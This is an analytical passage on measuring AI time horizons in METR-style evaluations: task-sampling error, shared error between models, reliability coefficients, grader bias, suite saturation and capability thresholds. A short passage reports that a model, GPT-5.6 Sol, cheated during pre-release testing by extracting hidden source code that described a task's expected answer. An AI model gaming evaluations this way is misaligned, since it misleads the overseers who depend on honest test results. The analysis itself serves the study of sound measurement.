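The −1 means the curve is read in reverse, from a success rate to a task length. This gives a single answer only if success falls steadily as tasks get longer, which isn't true of every kind of task. OpenAI found that a model's success on freelance programming jobs was unrelated to what the jobs paid, and METR has noted that pay should be a decent guide to how long such jobs take. When METR compared fields, it excluded a set of tasks from its main analysis if the link between length and success was too weak for most models.

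Even with a stated task distribution, an 80 percent success rate can mean an 80 percent chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or an 80 percent chance on a random task of that length. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) draws this distinction. The second is harder to achieve, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. Moss thinks METR measures roughly the first, but Alexander Barry, a METR researcher, replied that METR's method comes close to the second. Barry is probably right, because METR fits its curve to success rates across all tasks and has no separate term for each task's difficulty.

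A model has a different success curve, and therefore a different horizon, for each distribution of tasks. Suppose half of all 30-hour tasks are tidy, with clear instructions and quick feedback, and half are messy. Heron completes 80 percent of the tidy ones and 20 percent of the messy ones, so its overall rate is 50 percent and its horizon is 30 hours. If 80 percent of the tasks were tidy, Heron would complete 68 percent of them (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20), and with the slope from the six-task example its horizon would be about 67 hours. If 80 percent were messy, its horizon would be about 13 hours.

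Real suites favor tidy work because tasks need clear goals and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated most of their tasks for 16 signs of messiness, such as scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. The average task had about three, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Models also did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. METR's developers mostly write tasks that they think models will master within a year or two. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it doesn't produce a random sample of any wider set of tasks. METR calls the distribution behind its suite "not super well-defined".

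An evaluator could eliminate task-sampling error by defining the suite as the whole population of tasks. A horizon would then describe performance on those 228 tasks only. That might be enough for tracking whether models are improving, but not for a capability threshold, which is supposed to show what a model could do in the world, where most tasks are not in the suite.

Heron's 40-hour threshold specifies a task length but not a success rate or a distribution of tasks. If it had required success on half of the 40-hour projects in the company's records, evaluators could have sampled those projects at random, and a larger sample would have given a more precise estimate. As it stands, the team that measured 30 hours and the team that measured 45 may both be right, but about different kinds of work. If so, writing more tasks of the same kinds would not make their results agree.

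## Why shared errors cancel in comparisons and trends

Suppose both teams that tested Heron also tested its predecessor, Wren. The first team measures a horizon of 30 hours for Heron and 10 for Wren. If the second team's tasks are easier for both models to the same degree, it measures 45 and 15 hours. As with the two children and the faulty ruler, the comparison doesn't change, because Heron's horizon is three times as long as Wren's on both suites.

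But some of the second team's tasks may suit Heron better than Wren, perhaps because Heron's developer trained it heavily on cybersecurity and the second suite has more cybersecurity tasks. The second team might then measure Wren at only 12 hours, and the ratio would be 3.75. A comparison is therefore more reliable than a level only to the extent that the two models' measurements share an error.

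### Four parts of a score

Statisticians separate the shared error from the rest by treating each result as a sum. If *x<sub>mi</sub>* is the score of model *m* on task *i*, then

*x<sub>mi</sub>* = μ + *a<sub>m</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>* + *c<sub>mi</sub>* + *e<sub>mi</sub>*

Here μ is the average score of all models on all the tasks that could have been in the suite, and *a<sub>m</sub>* is how far model *m* is above or below that average. Their sum is the model's level. The task effect *b<sub>i</sub>* is how easy task *i* is for models in general. The model-by-task interaction *c<sub>mi</sub>* is how much better or worse model *m* does on task *i* than its level and the task's easiness would predict. The noise *e<sub>mi</sub>* is chance variation between attempts.

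Averaging over a suite of *n* tasks gives

average score = μ + *a<sub>m</sub>* + *b̄* + *c̄<sub>m</sub>* + *ē<sub>m</sub>*

where a bar means an average over the suite. The last three terms are errors. Only *b̄* has no *m* attached, because it is the same for every model that takes the test. It is the shared error.

If evaluators draw the tasks independently and give the model *k* attempts at each, the variance of the measured level is

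*s*² = (σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>c</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²/*k*)/*n*

where each σ² is the variance of one kind of effect and *s* is the typical size of the error. The proportion of this variance that comes from the task effect is also the correlation between two models' errors:

ρ = σ<sub>b</sub>²/(σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>c</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²/*k*)

If ρ is 1, the suite shifts all models by the same amount. If it is 0, each model's error is its own.

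Evaluators can't estimate ρ from one model's results, because a task that every model fails looks the same in Heron's record as a task that only Heron fails. They need several models' results on the same tasks. The statistical model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data gives each task a single difficulty for all AI models, but also allows one model's attempts at a task to agree more than that difficulty would predict.

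ρ does not depend on the number of tasks, so a larger suite makes levels and comparisons more precise in the same proportion, without increasing the share of the error that cancels. Extra attempts per task raise ρ by reducing noise, which is a small part of the total error but a much larger part of what remains after the shared error cancels. They therefore improve comparisons more than levels. In the earlier example, going from six attempts per task to an unlimited number cut the typical error in Heron's level by only 4 percent. If ρ were 0.8 with six attempts, the same change would cut the typical error in a comparison with a similar model by 22 percent.

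The same reasoning applies approximately to the logarithm of a time horizon, although a time horizon isn't an average score. With base-2 logarithms, an error of one unit makes the horizon twice or half as long as it should be.

### The difference between two models

Subtracting Wren's result from Heron's removes *b̄*, leaving the true difference plus each model's own interaction and noise. Each model's own error has variance *s*²(1 − ρ), and the two variances add up:

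variance of a difference = 2*s*²(1 − ρ)

This is smaller than *s*², the variance of a single level, only if ρ is greater than 1/2. A comparison removes the shared error but adds a second model's own error, so when models share less than half of their error variance, the difference between them is less certain than either level.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 typical errors each way, so if that distance is one doubling, *s* is 1/1.96, or about 0.51 doublings. If ρ is 0.8, the typical error in a difference is 0.51 × √0.4, or 0.32 doublings, and the interval extends 0.63 doublings each way. The ratio of two horizons is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 1.55 (2<sup>0.63</sup>) in both directions. If Heron's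 horizon measures three times Wren's, the interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.9 to 4.7.

### The slope of a trend

To estimate a trend, analysts plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date *t* and fit a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is 1 divided by the slope. The usual least-squares formula is

slope = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)*y*/Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

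where *y* is the log horizon, *t̄* is the average release date, and Σ means a sum over all models. An error that adds the same amount to every *y* is multiplied by Σ(*t* − *t̄*), which is always zero. Shared error moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. Only each model's own error affects the slope:

variance of the slope = *s*²(1 − ρ)/Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

For ten models released at even intervals over 24 months, with horizons that double every four months, the sum in the denominator is about 587. If each level is uncertain by a factor of 2 and ρ = 0.8, the 95 percent interval for the slope is about ±7 percent, or a doubling time between 3.7 and 4.3 months. The table gives the results for other values of ρ with the same uncertainty in each level.

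| Correlation ρ | Ratio of two models known to within a factor of | Slope known to within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | ±17% |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | ±13% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | ±12% |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | ±10% |
| 0.8 | 1.55 | ±7% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | ±5% |

The slope is known to within ±17 percent even if the models share none of their error, because the models cover a long period. The horizon doubles six times in 24 months, a 64-fold increase, so an error of half a doubling in each model is small by comparison. If the same ten models had come out within six months, the horizon would have grown less than threefold, and the slope would be uncertain by ±30 percent at ρ = 0.8 and ±66 percent at ρ = 0. A long record and a high correlation both make a trend more precise, but a long record isn't available when a policy depends on detecting a change of speed within a few months.

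Thomas Kwa, the first author of the time-horizon paper, made a similar point for METR in January 2026. He wrote that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. Those values are 2.6 doublings apart, but the best models' horizons doubled almost 12 times between GPT-2 in 2019 and the models of 2025.

Testing more models makes the estimate of the line's slope more precise but improves the estimate of its height only a little. With *N* models, the variance of the line's height at the average release date is *s*²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*), which never falls below *s*²ρ. At ρ = 0.8, ten models determine the height to within a factor of about 1.9, and a thousand would hardly narrow that range.

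An error shared by every measurement shifts the date at which the trend reaches a threshold. If every horizon is really half its measured length, the trend reaches any given threshold one doubling time later than it appears to, four months in this example. Kwa and colleagues used this to argue that their forecasts could be useful despite large errors in level. At their doubling time of about seven months, even a tenfold error in every measurement would shift a forecast by only about 23 months. A tenfold error may be tolerable when forecasting the next decade, but not when deciding whether to release a model next week.

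### What the formula leaves out

Real models scatter around the trend line. One developer may release a model ahead of the trend, and another may release a cheap one behind it. The formula above ignores this scatter, so it gives only the test's uncertainty in measuring the slope through these ten models. Calculating the uncertainty in the underlying rate of progress requires adding the variance of the scatter to *s*²(1 − ρ). If models are typically half a doubling above or below the line, the uncertainty at ρ = 0.8 grows from ±7 percent to ±18 percent.

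The formula also assumes that every model has the same typical error and that every pair has the same correlation. METR's first published trend suggests that these assumptions lead the formula to understate the uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days, or roughly ±19 percent. They calculated this interval by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, so, like the formula, it excludes scatter. For twelve models spread evenly over six years, the formula gives only ±9 percent, even at ρ = 0.

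One likely reason is that the models did not all share the same error. GPT-2's two-second horizon depends on very different tasks from the 110-minute horizon of OpenAI's o3. If a suite's hour-long tasks are too easy, the measured horizons of recent models all rise while GPT-2's stays the same, so the trend line becomes steeper.

Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* used a later suite and a different statistical method, and found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. This interval is about as wide as the one in the ten-model example at ρ = 0, and Moss considers it too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

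### Do overlapping intervals mean that models are tied?

METR's chart shows each model's horizon with its own confidence interval, and the intervals of successive models often overlap. Critics have argued that METR's test therefore can't distinguish between models that are obviously different, such as GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. A METR researcher agreed that the intervals are large, but replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so the differences between models are generally significant. He added that METR probably needs a better way to present the uncertainty.

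The critics' test is too strict. If each interval extends a factor of 2 both ways, two intervals overlap unless one horizon is more than four times the other. But the ratio of the two horizons is known to within a factor of 2.7 at ρ = 0 and 1.55 at ρ = 0.8, so a smaller gap is enough to show that the models differ. If horizons double every four months, two leading models would have to be released eight months apart for their intervals to separate. A test based on the ratio could distinguish models released a little under six months apart at ρ = 0, and two and a half months apart at ρ = 0.8.

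*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of a robotics model, says that checking whether two intervals overlap is "the wrong comparison" when both come from the same data, because their errors are correlated. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks for coding agents, uses intervals that ignore this correlation. Its most cautious calculation could separate 78 of 171 pairs of models, and it notes that intervals based on paired results could be narrower.

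A paired bootstrap produces such intervals. It works like METR's bootstrap, except that the analyst scores both models on each artificial suite and records the difference between their scores. An easy suite raises both scores, so it has little effect on the difference. *fev-bench* (2025), which compares forecasting models, reports bootstrap intervals only for pairs of models, because a single model's interval doesn't measure how its errors relate to another model's.

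Still, METR's reply depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Kwa and colleagues estimated the November 2023 version of GPT-4 at about 9 minutes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 18, a ratio of 2.1. If both levels are uncertain by a factor of 2, that difference is significant only if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is above about 0.4. The critics' example uses the March 2023 version, which was weaker, so it should be easier to settle.

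Kwa claims less for comparisons than his colleague does. He wrote in his January note for METR that the error bars for relative comparisons are "a bit smaller" than those for levels, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. The arithmetic supports him, because with levels uncertain by a factor of 2, a 20 percent lead would be significant only if ρ were about 0.97. Comparisons can usually distinguish models a generation apart, but they can't show which of two closely matched models is ahead.

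### How much error do models share?

There seems to be no published estimate of ρ for time horizons. Kwa and colleagues describe the errors as "highly correlated between models" without giving a number, but they report that the correlation between two models' success rates across tasks averages about 0.73. The value of ρ is probably lower, because that correlation partly reflects almost every model passing short tasks and failing long ones, and the time-horizon method already accounts for task length.

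For their other figure, they used each model's horizon to predict its success rate on each task, given the task's length, and then correlated how far the models beat or missed those predictions. The average correlation was 0.38. This is closer to ρ, since it concerns tasks that are unusually easy or hard for their length, but it is probably too low. The models had only about eight attempts per task, and chance in those attempts weakens the correlation. They also divided each difference by the predicted success rate, which gives great weight to an occasional success on a task that a model was expected to fail.

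An average over all pairs can also hide differences between them. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, the host points out that models from GPT-4 onward succeed on much more similar sets of tasks than earlier models do. Rein did not know why and thought it might be an artifact of the test. GPT-2 can't use the software that lets newer models take actions and call tools, so METR had to test it differently. If the pattern is real, the overall averages understate ρ for comparisons between recent models, which are the ones that matter for policy.

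Some evidence comes from MMLU, a simpler test made up of multiple-choice exam questions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) divided up the uncertainty in MMLU scores. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, and the interaction between questions and models for 10.5 percent. If these percentages applied to a single model, ρ would be nearly 0.9. But they appear to describe an average over several models, and averaging shrinks the interaction while leaving the question effect unchanged. With four models, for example, ρ for any one pair would be about 0.66.

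Kwa's remark suggests a similar value, with ρ between about 0.6 and 0.7 if "a bit smaller" means 10 to 25 percent smaller. A range of 0.4 to 0.8 is reasonable for now. At the low end, the ratio of two horizons is slightly less certain than either level. At the high end, it is clearly more certain, though still uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. The slope of a two-year trend is well known across the whole range, so the case for relying on trends depends much less on ρ than the case for relying on comparisons.

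Anyone with results for each task could narrow the range by using a paired bootstrap, which gives the variance of the difference directly. When two models have equally uncertain levels, ρ is 1 minus that variance divided by 2*s*². METR has published the data needed to do this for dozens of pairs of models.

### Generalizability theory and cut scores

Educational researchers faced the same problem long before AI developers did. A student's exam result depends partly on which questions were on the paper and who marked it. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory, set out in a 1972 book, to measure both effects and work out how many questions or examiners a reliable exam needs. When the theory is applied to AI tests, the model takes the place of the student.

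The theory distinguishes two kinds of error. Relative error variance includes only what changes the differences between students, while absolute error variance also includes what moves everyone up or down together. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives general formulas for both. For models tested on one suite they become

relative error variance = (σ<sub>c</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²/*k*)/*n* = *s*²(1 − ρ)

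absolute error variance = (σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>c</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²/*k*)/*n* = *s*²

The earlier results follow from these. The variance of a level is the absolute error variance, the variance of a difference is twice the relative error variance, and the variance of a slope is the relative error variance divided by Σ(*t* − *t̄*)².

Each kind of error has its own measure of reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true variance between students divided by that variance plus the error variance. The generalizability coefficient uses relative error and suits rankings. The dependability coefficient uses absolute error and suits decisions that depend on the score itself, such as whether a student has passed. In Kishore's simulated data, AI models grade written requests by 120 learners of English. One model with one version of the instructions has a reliability of 0.74 for ranking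 the learners and 0.67 for placing them on the scale.

A capability threshold works like a pass mark, or cut score. In 1977 Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed a version of the dependability coefficient that takes account of where the cut score is. If the cut score is λ and the average of the group is μ, their index is

Φ(λ) = [σ<sub>a</sub>² + (μ − λ)²]/[σ<sub>a</sub>² + (μ − λ)² + absolute error variance]

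where σ<sub>a</sub>² is the true variance between students, or here between models. Suppose that a group of models typically differ from their average by one doubling, and that *s* is 0.51 doublings. If the group's average is exactly at the threshold, the index is 0.79. If the average is two doublings away, it rises to 0.95, because most models are then so clearly on one side that an error won't change the verdict. The same suite can be good enough for one threshold and too crude for another.

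The index uses absolute error, so a high ρ doesn't improve it. It rates a test for a whole group rather than a single verdict, but the verdict on Heron has the same weakness. Heron's measured horizon was 30 hours, which is 0.42 doublings below the 40-hour threshold and within one typical error of it. If its true horizon were exactly 40 hours, about one suite in five would still give a measurement of 30 or less, even if the measurements of every other model tested on that suite shifted by the same amount.

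### Errors from graders

Evaluators often need a judge to score open-ended work such as a research plan or a written answer, and the judge is frequently another AI model. If the judge is strict, it lowers every model's score, and that error cancels when the models are compared. A preference for one model's style does not cancel, because it affects the models' scores unequally.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out what this means for the size of a test. With *n* test items and *j* judges, the relative error variance is

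σ<sub>mi</sub>²/*n* + σ<sub>mj</sub>²/*j* + σ<sub>mij</sub>²/(*nj*) + noise

The first term is the model-by-task interaction. The second comes from judges favoring particular models. It contains no *n*, so having the same judge grade more answers measures its preference more precisely but does not reduce this error. With one judge and unlimited items, the generalizability coefficient cannot exceed σ<sub>a</sub>²/(σ<sub>a</sub>² + σ<sub>mj</sub>²).

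To measure that ceiling, Anand collected 350,000 judgments. Nine AI judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) from 0 to 5 on four sets of items, scoring each answer three times. The ceilings ranged from 0.60 to 0.79, all below the conventional standard of 0.8. On the worst set, MT-Bench, a 30-item test would need 25 judges to reach that standard.

The result depends heavily on the choice of judges. The nine judges included three chosen for experimental reasons, one of them deliberately weak. With only the six current models as judges, three of the four ceilings rose above 0.8 and MT-Bench's reached 0.798, so the ceiling is not always low enough to matter. Similar models were still difficult to compare. Among the ten most advanced models, true differences between systems made up only 2 to 4 percent of the variation in scores on three of the four sets.

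Changing the question helped more than adding judges. When Anand showed a judge two answers side by side and asked which was better, the ceiling rose to 0.986, so one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, so evaluators who use this method have to show each pair in both orders.

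## How far the choice of tasks moves a level

METR publishes a confidence interval with each time horizon, and the intervals for recent models are wide. Kwa's January note for METR gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa adds that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

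If horizons double every four months, each of these intervals covers about 14 months of progress. A threshold of 10 hours would fall inside both, so neither result could show whether the model had reached it.

### Intervals near the top of the suite

METR's intervals used to extend by a factor of about 2 in each direction. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends by a factor of 2.3 downward and 5.5 upward. The upper side has grown because of saturation, which means that the best models solve nearly all the tasks in a suite.

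Only 19 tasks in the suite take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Its failures on the others are the main reason the fitted curve falls at those lengths. When the bootstrap draws an artificial suite that happens to omit many of those failures, mostly successes remain, and the curve crosses 50 percent far beyond the longest task. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of METR's longest task. The lengths of the long tasks are also the least reliable, because METR more often had to estimate how long they take a person.

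METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite of 228 tasks as nearly saturated. The warning about measurements above 16 hours dates from May 8, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum analysis of a newer model, shows how much the choice of tasks can affect an estimate. It uses 37 public benchmarks to measure what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning first. The estimated time horizon is 7.2 hours, with an interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit. Astra scores at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, so those ten can't show the upper limit of its ability.

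A saturated suite can still show that a model has passed a low threshold. For example, the interval for Opus 4.6 excludes a horizon of four hours. But a saturated suite is much worse at showing that a model is below a high threshold, which a developer has to show to go without the stricter safeguards.

### One model, two suites

METR has in effect compared two task suites once, when it replaced its original suite of about 170 tasks with the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. The measured time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from about 9 minutes to about 4, while that of the March 2023 version fell only from 5 minutes to 4. The two suites have many tasks in common, so results from two entirely separate suites would probably differ more.

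In a second example, from his March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated every horizon using only the 194 private tasks out of 228. The instructions for the other 34 are public online, often with solutions, so a model may have seen them in training. For most models the result changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

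Nearly all of that fall came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research engineering, such as speeding up a program or training a small chatbot. Opus 4.5 already passed one of the five every time. On the other four, it succeeded in 25 percent of attempts on average, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 97 percent.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. Barry thinks the scores are real, because RE-Bench tasks reward repeated small improvements to a program and Opus 4.6 is good at that kind of work in other tests too. If the scores are real, METR would have been equally justified in publishing either figure, since the private suite is free of any suspicion of cheating and the full suite has more long tasks.

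The two figures also show model-by-task interaction in real data. On the full suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had 2.4 times that. If Opus 4.5 changed as little as most models did when Barry removed the public tasks, the ratio falls to about 1.4. The ratio would then have changed almost as much as the level of Opus 4.6, because the tasks that caused the error suited Opus 4.6 much better than Opus 4.5.

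### Errors that the interval leaves out

Barry tested two of the interval's assumptions, exact human times and a logistic curve.

The human times are noisy. Where METR relied on expert estimates of task length, about 80 percent were within a factor of 4 of the true value. To measure the effect on horizons, Barry added artificial noise to the times, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and Barry estimates an overall reduction of 25 to 40 percent for METR's usual curve. The method is rough, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry could not rule out a true effect anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

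A simpler check is to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, in case the longest times are exaggerated. That lowers the horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15 percent. Noise of this kind made little difference to models older than Opus 4.5, whose horizons were further below the longest tasks in the suite.

Errors that shift all the human times in the same direction would matter more. ErnestScribbler found that such an error, if it were as large as the typical difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3.

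Barry also replaced the logistic curve with 11 alternatives, some of which assume that a model will occasionally fail even at trivial tasks. The reasonable choices gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were lower than METR's. One of the simplest alternatives gives every model the same slope. It best predicted results on task families that Barry had left out of the calculation, and it puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version predicts better than METR's on 11 of 12 measures. They then improved on it by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. In their version, going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

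These errors overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. After Barry corrected for noise, four different curves gave estimates for Opus 4.6 of between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, a much narrower range than before.

The table ranks the sources of error by their likely effect on Opus 4.6, with the choice of tasks first. The order is close to Barry's.

| Source of error | Effect on a horizon of 12 hours | Does METR's interval allow for it? |
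|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours | Yes |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% lower | Yes, as one possible suite |
| Noise in the human times | 25–40% lower, but possibly 0–60% | No |
| Shape of the curve | Up to about a third lower | No |
| Counting no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower | No |
| Giving large task families full weight | Less than 10% | No |

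Mistakes also add to the uncertainty. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting that had made the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12.

Cheating has since become another large source of error. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. There is no neutral way to score them. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures assumes it could not have done the work honestly. Dropping them leaves fewer attempts on the tasks where the model cheated.

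### An eight-hour threshold

No framework sets a threshold at a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours, but Opus 4.6 shows what could happen if a developer promised stricter security for any model that reached it.

| Method | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Past eight hours? |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, METR's curve | 11 h 59 min | Yes |
| All tasks, same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min | Yes |
| All tasks, corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | No |
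| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | No |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | No |

Opus 4.6 passes the threshold on the full suite but not on the private tasks. A developer free to choose its method after seeing the results could reach either verdict and defend it with good arguments.

METR's interval partly allows for this, since it extends down to 5.3 hours. If its lower half follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Opus 4.6 would fall below eight hours on about one artificial suite in six. The figure in the last row of the table results from only two reasonable changes, yet it is almost exactly at the bottom of the interval.

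The verdict would also change if the threshold required an 80 percent success rate. Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon is only about 1 hour 10 minutes, so the model would fall far short of an eight-hour threshold on every row.

At four months per doubling, the difference between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes equals about three months of progress. The developer would not be in doubt for long, because its next model or the one after would probably pass the threshold on either suite. But it would have to decide about Opus 4.6 during those months, and if it relied on the lower figure, it might release the model and store its weights under the weaker rules.

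### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's suite in November 2026, partly to deal with saturation. When tested on the longer tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete work that would take a person about a week, and the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports both figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and attributes them to the news site The Information. A working week is about 40 hours, longer than any task in the old suite.

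For tasks this long, evaluators must also choose how to measure length when the work can be divided. A typical one-hour task, such as finding a bug, is a single piece of work, but a team can usually divide a month-long software project into smaller parts. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Most long projects fall between a single piece of work and a set of separate problems. Cotra compares many of them to a school test of a hundred questions, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take instead of one person. If ten people could finish a 400-hour project in 40 hours, it would count as a 40-hour task. A model that could barely complete such projects would then have a horizon a tenth as long, although its abilities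 would be the same.

The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Judgment is harder to train than coding. A developer can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

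The results matter most for the thresholds on AI research. Anthropic's threshold is whether models can replace all of its research staff, who both write code and decide what is worth testing. Today's models would have a horizon of about a week on a suite of programming tasks, but they couldn't yet do test-design tasks of any length. A single horizon for "AI research" would depend mostly on how many tasks of each kind the evaluators included.

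### Differences between fields

The gap between fields can be much larger than any of the errors in the ranking. In July 2025 METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, most of them outside its usual kind of work. In software, science questions, math contests and competitive programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. In visual computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs through the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes in visual computer use.

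The method was cruder than METR's usual one, because many benchmarks publish only an overall score. In those cases METR assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as in its own suite, and calculated which horizon would produce the published score. When METR tested this shortcut on its own suite, the results were within a factor of 2 of those from its usual method, and usually within 25 percent, so errors of that size can't explain a gap of 40 times or more.

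The meaning of the gap is less clear. In OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, 75 percent of the failures its developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. A model that can't click reliably will fail short tasks as well as long ones, and better tools might fix the problem quickly. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's structure as text. Computer use has improved a great deal since then, so the gap has probably changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark.

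A horizon has no useful meaning in some fields. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 percent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67 percent about videos between 30 minutes and an hour. Success fell so slowly that METR's curve would reach 50 percent only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. That figure is weak evidence of the model's ability, because a question about a long video is often no harder than one about a short clip.

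The nine benchmarks probably understate how much horizons vary, because people tend to build benchmarks in fields where AI is already making progress. Kwa notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

The mix of fields can even change which model comes first. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads the overall index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 points to Astra's 164.

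### Benchmarks and work inside companies

Developers have begun to publish how well AI agents perform on the work of the developers' own staff, which is closer to what the thresholds on AI research describe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls the result a "jagged frontier". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks in the software that runs trained models. If a suite drawn entirely from this work had three checks for every coding task, the agents would score about 66 percent. With three coding tasks for every check, they would score about 39 percent.

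Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares this kind of data with METR's scale. METR has not measured all the models involved, so Naam uses horizons that others have extrapolated from the Epoch index. At an 80 percent success rate, these horizons are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The ratios imply 80 percent horizons of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and about nine minutes on Google's.

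Part of this gap comes from measuring the horizon at 80 percent success. Udinmwen also reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If the 12-minute figure describes the same agents, their success falls more slowly with task length than is typical on METR's original suite, with a slope β of about 0.57 compared with an average of about 0.87. A shallower curve makes the 80 percent horizon a smaller fraction of the 50 percent one, which would account for a bit more than a factor of 2 in the gap. The gap at 50 percent would then be closer to 14 times than 33.

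Impossible tasks may account for more of it. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. Real work includes requests that nobody could fulfill as written, and evaluators usually remove these from benchmarks. If one task in ten were impossible, a model would need to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. At METR's average slope, including the impossible tasks would cut the model's 80 percent horizon by more than half, but its 50 percent horizon by only about a quarter.

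Even after generous allowances for both, a severalfold gap remains, which is consistent with other evidence. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks whether it passes set tests.

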